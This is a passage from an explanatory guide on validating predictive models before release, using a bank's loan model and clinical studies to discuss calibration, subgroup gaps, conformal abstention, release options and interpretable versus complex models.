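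7. **Test staff with the final display.** A test with an earlier display may not predict how they will respond.
8. **Run a silent test or a trial, then monitor outcomes.** If the decision itself affects the outcome, as treatment does, a silent test cannot show whether the model helps.

If the bank retrains the model at any point, it should repeat the steps from the fourth onwards.

### When results conflict

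The bank should agree on rules for handling conflicting results before it sees them, because people who want to release a model can usually find a reason to discount a bad result.

If calibration is good but an explanation shows something strange, the reviewer should investigate before release. The pneumonia example shows why good calibration is not a reason to dismiss it. If the explanation looks sensible but calibration is poor, she should not trust the probabilities, but she may be able to repair them. Eight of Bin Tareaf and colleagues' models had calibration errors of 0.23 to 0.29 because training had given extra weight to the rare heart attack cases. Recalibration reduced the errors to 0.005 or less without harming the ranking.

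When SHAP and a rerun of the model suggest different effects for changing an input, the rerun is right about what the model does. If results from two sites differ, those from the site where people will use the model should count more.

A good overall result is not a reason to accept a bad result for one group. At the threshold Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose for screening, their readable model detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's. If a group is too small to give a clear result, the reviewer should record the model's performance for that group as unknown, not as a pass.

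### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

A model can abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. Abstaining helps only if the person can get information that the model lacks.

For example, the bank could send the 350 trial applicants who scored 0.15 to loan officers. Seventy of them would default. Suppose the officers speak to the applicants and refuse 30 of these 70, but also 40 of the 280 who would repay. The bank avoids losses of 2,340 and gives up profits of 880, so it gains 1,460, or about 4 per application. The reviews are worthwhile financially if each costs less than that, but 40 people who would have repaid are denied loans.

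Conformal prediction is one way to identify uncertain cases. It lists the plausible outcomes for each person instead of giving a single answer. The software uses past cases to set the cut-off for "plausible" so that the list includes the true outcome for, say, 90% of people. If both outcomes are on the list, the model abstains.

The 90% is only an average. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart attack study, the lists included the true outcome for 94% of women but 86% of men, and for only 82% of people aged 60 or over. When the model gave a single answer in this older group, it was wrong 44% of the time. With separate cut-offs by age and sex, the lists included the true outcome for about 90% of people in every group, which was an increase for the oldest people and a decrease for the youngest. But the model then abstained on 71% of people aged 60 or over, so a hospital would need enough staff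 to handle those cases.

### The possible decisions

| Decision | When it is suitable | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Every claim has good evidence and no serious objection remains | New outcomes show that applicants who score 0.15 default less than 22% of the time |
| Release with limits | The evidence covers only some people, places or uses | Use the model only at branches that took part in the trial |
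| Abstain on uncertain cases | The model is reliable elsewhere and staff can add information | Officers decide for applicants who score 0.15 |
| Repair and test again | The fault is known and can be corrected | Recalibrate the scores and rerun the advice |
| Reject | The data cannot support the intended use, or a safer model works as well | The bank's records of defaults turn out to be unreliable |

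On the evidence above, the bank could release the model with limits and have officers decide for applicants who score 0.15. It could lend automatically to those who score 0.05, of whom only 5% defaulted in the trial. It can be less sure about refusing those who score 0.25, because their true default rate is probably between 23% and 37% and may be only just above the threshold. The bank should therefore make it easy for them to appeal.

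### Replacing the model with a readable one

According to Jia and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because if an explanation matched a model completely, nobody would need the original model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions whenever possible, and says that this does not generally reduce accuracy.

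A summary can leave things out without being false, so the first part of the argument goes too far. For example, "With low debt, you would have got the loan" can be true. But a reviewer who has only summaries may miss a fault that they leave out. Reading the model itself reduces that risk, and the small loan model can be read this way.

Even good estimates of feature importance can differ from the true importance. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested KernelSHAP on an interpretable model whose exact feature ranking they knew. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, KernelSHAP's agreement with the exact ranking was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500.

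Recent accuracy comparisons are mixed. In the heart attack study, the readable model had an AUC of 0.843 without the leaked features, compared with 0.844 for the best of the other nine models. The readable model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate one took 19 minutes. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that a clinician can work through with a printed table and a calculator. Its AUCs on three small medical datasets were 0.80, 0.98 and 0.92.

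Other results favour complex models. In the ventilator study, the chosen neural network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression. However, the other complex models did no better than logistic regression, and Jia and colleagues did not test a modern additive model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, boosted trees scored 0.974, a decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression 0.358. The paper's own readable neural network scored lower than boosted trees on six of the seven datasets, usually by 0.02 or less.

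Another objection is that models described as readable may be too complicated to check. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a similar model for predicting hospital readmissions had more than 4,000. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves in such models are often too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. Koike's alternative limits each term to one smooth hill or valley over at most two features. This model was about as accurate as ordinary additive models, but usually less accurate than models that allow complex terms for pairs of features.

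A readable model also needs the other checks. The readable model in the heart attack study was badly calibrated until the researchers corrected it. Its sex terms were visible, but deleting them reduced the gap between men and women in the share of heart attacks detected only from 13 percentage points to 4, because other features carried some of the same information. Separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap to about 1 point, and worked equally well for boosted trees. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal effects, since adding or removing other features can change them.

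*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a complex model only if its advantage is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. In the bank's trial, a complex model that avoided one more default would have earned the bank 78 more, about 1% of the profit. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the bank should keep the interpretable model.
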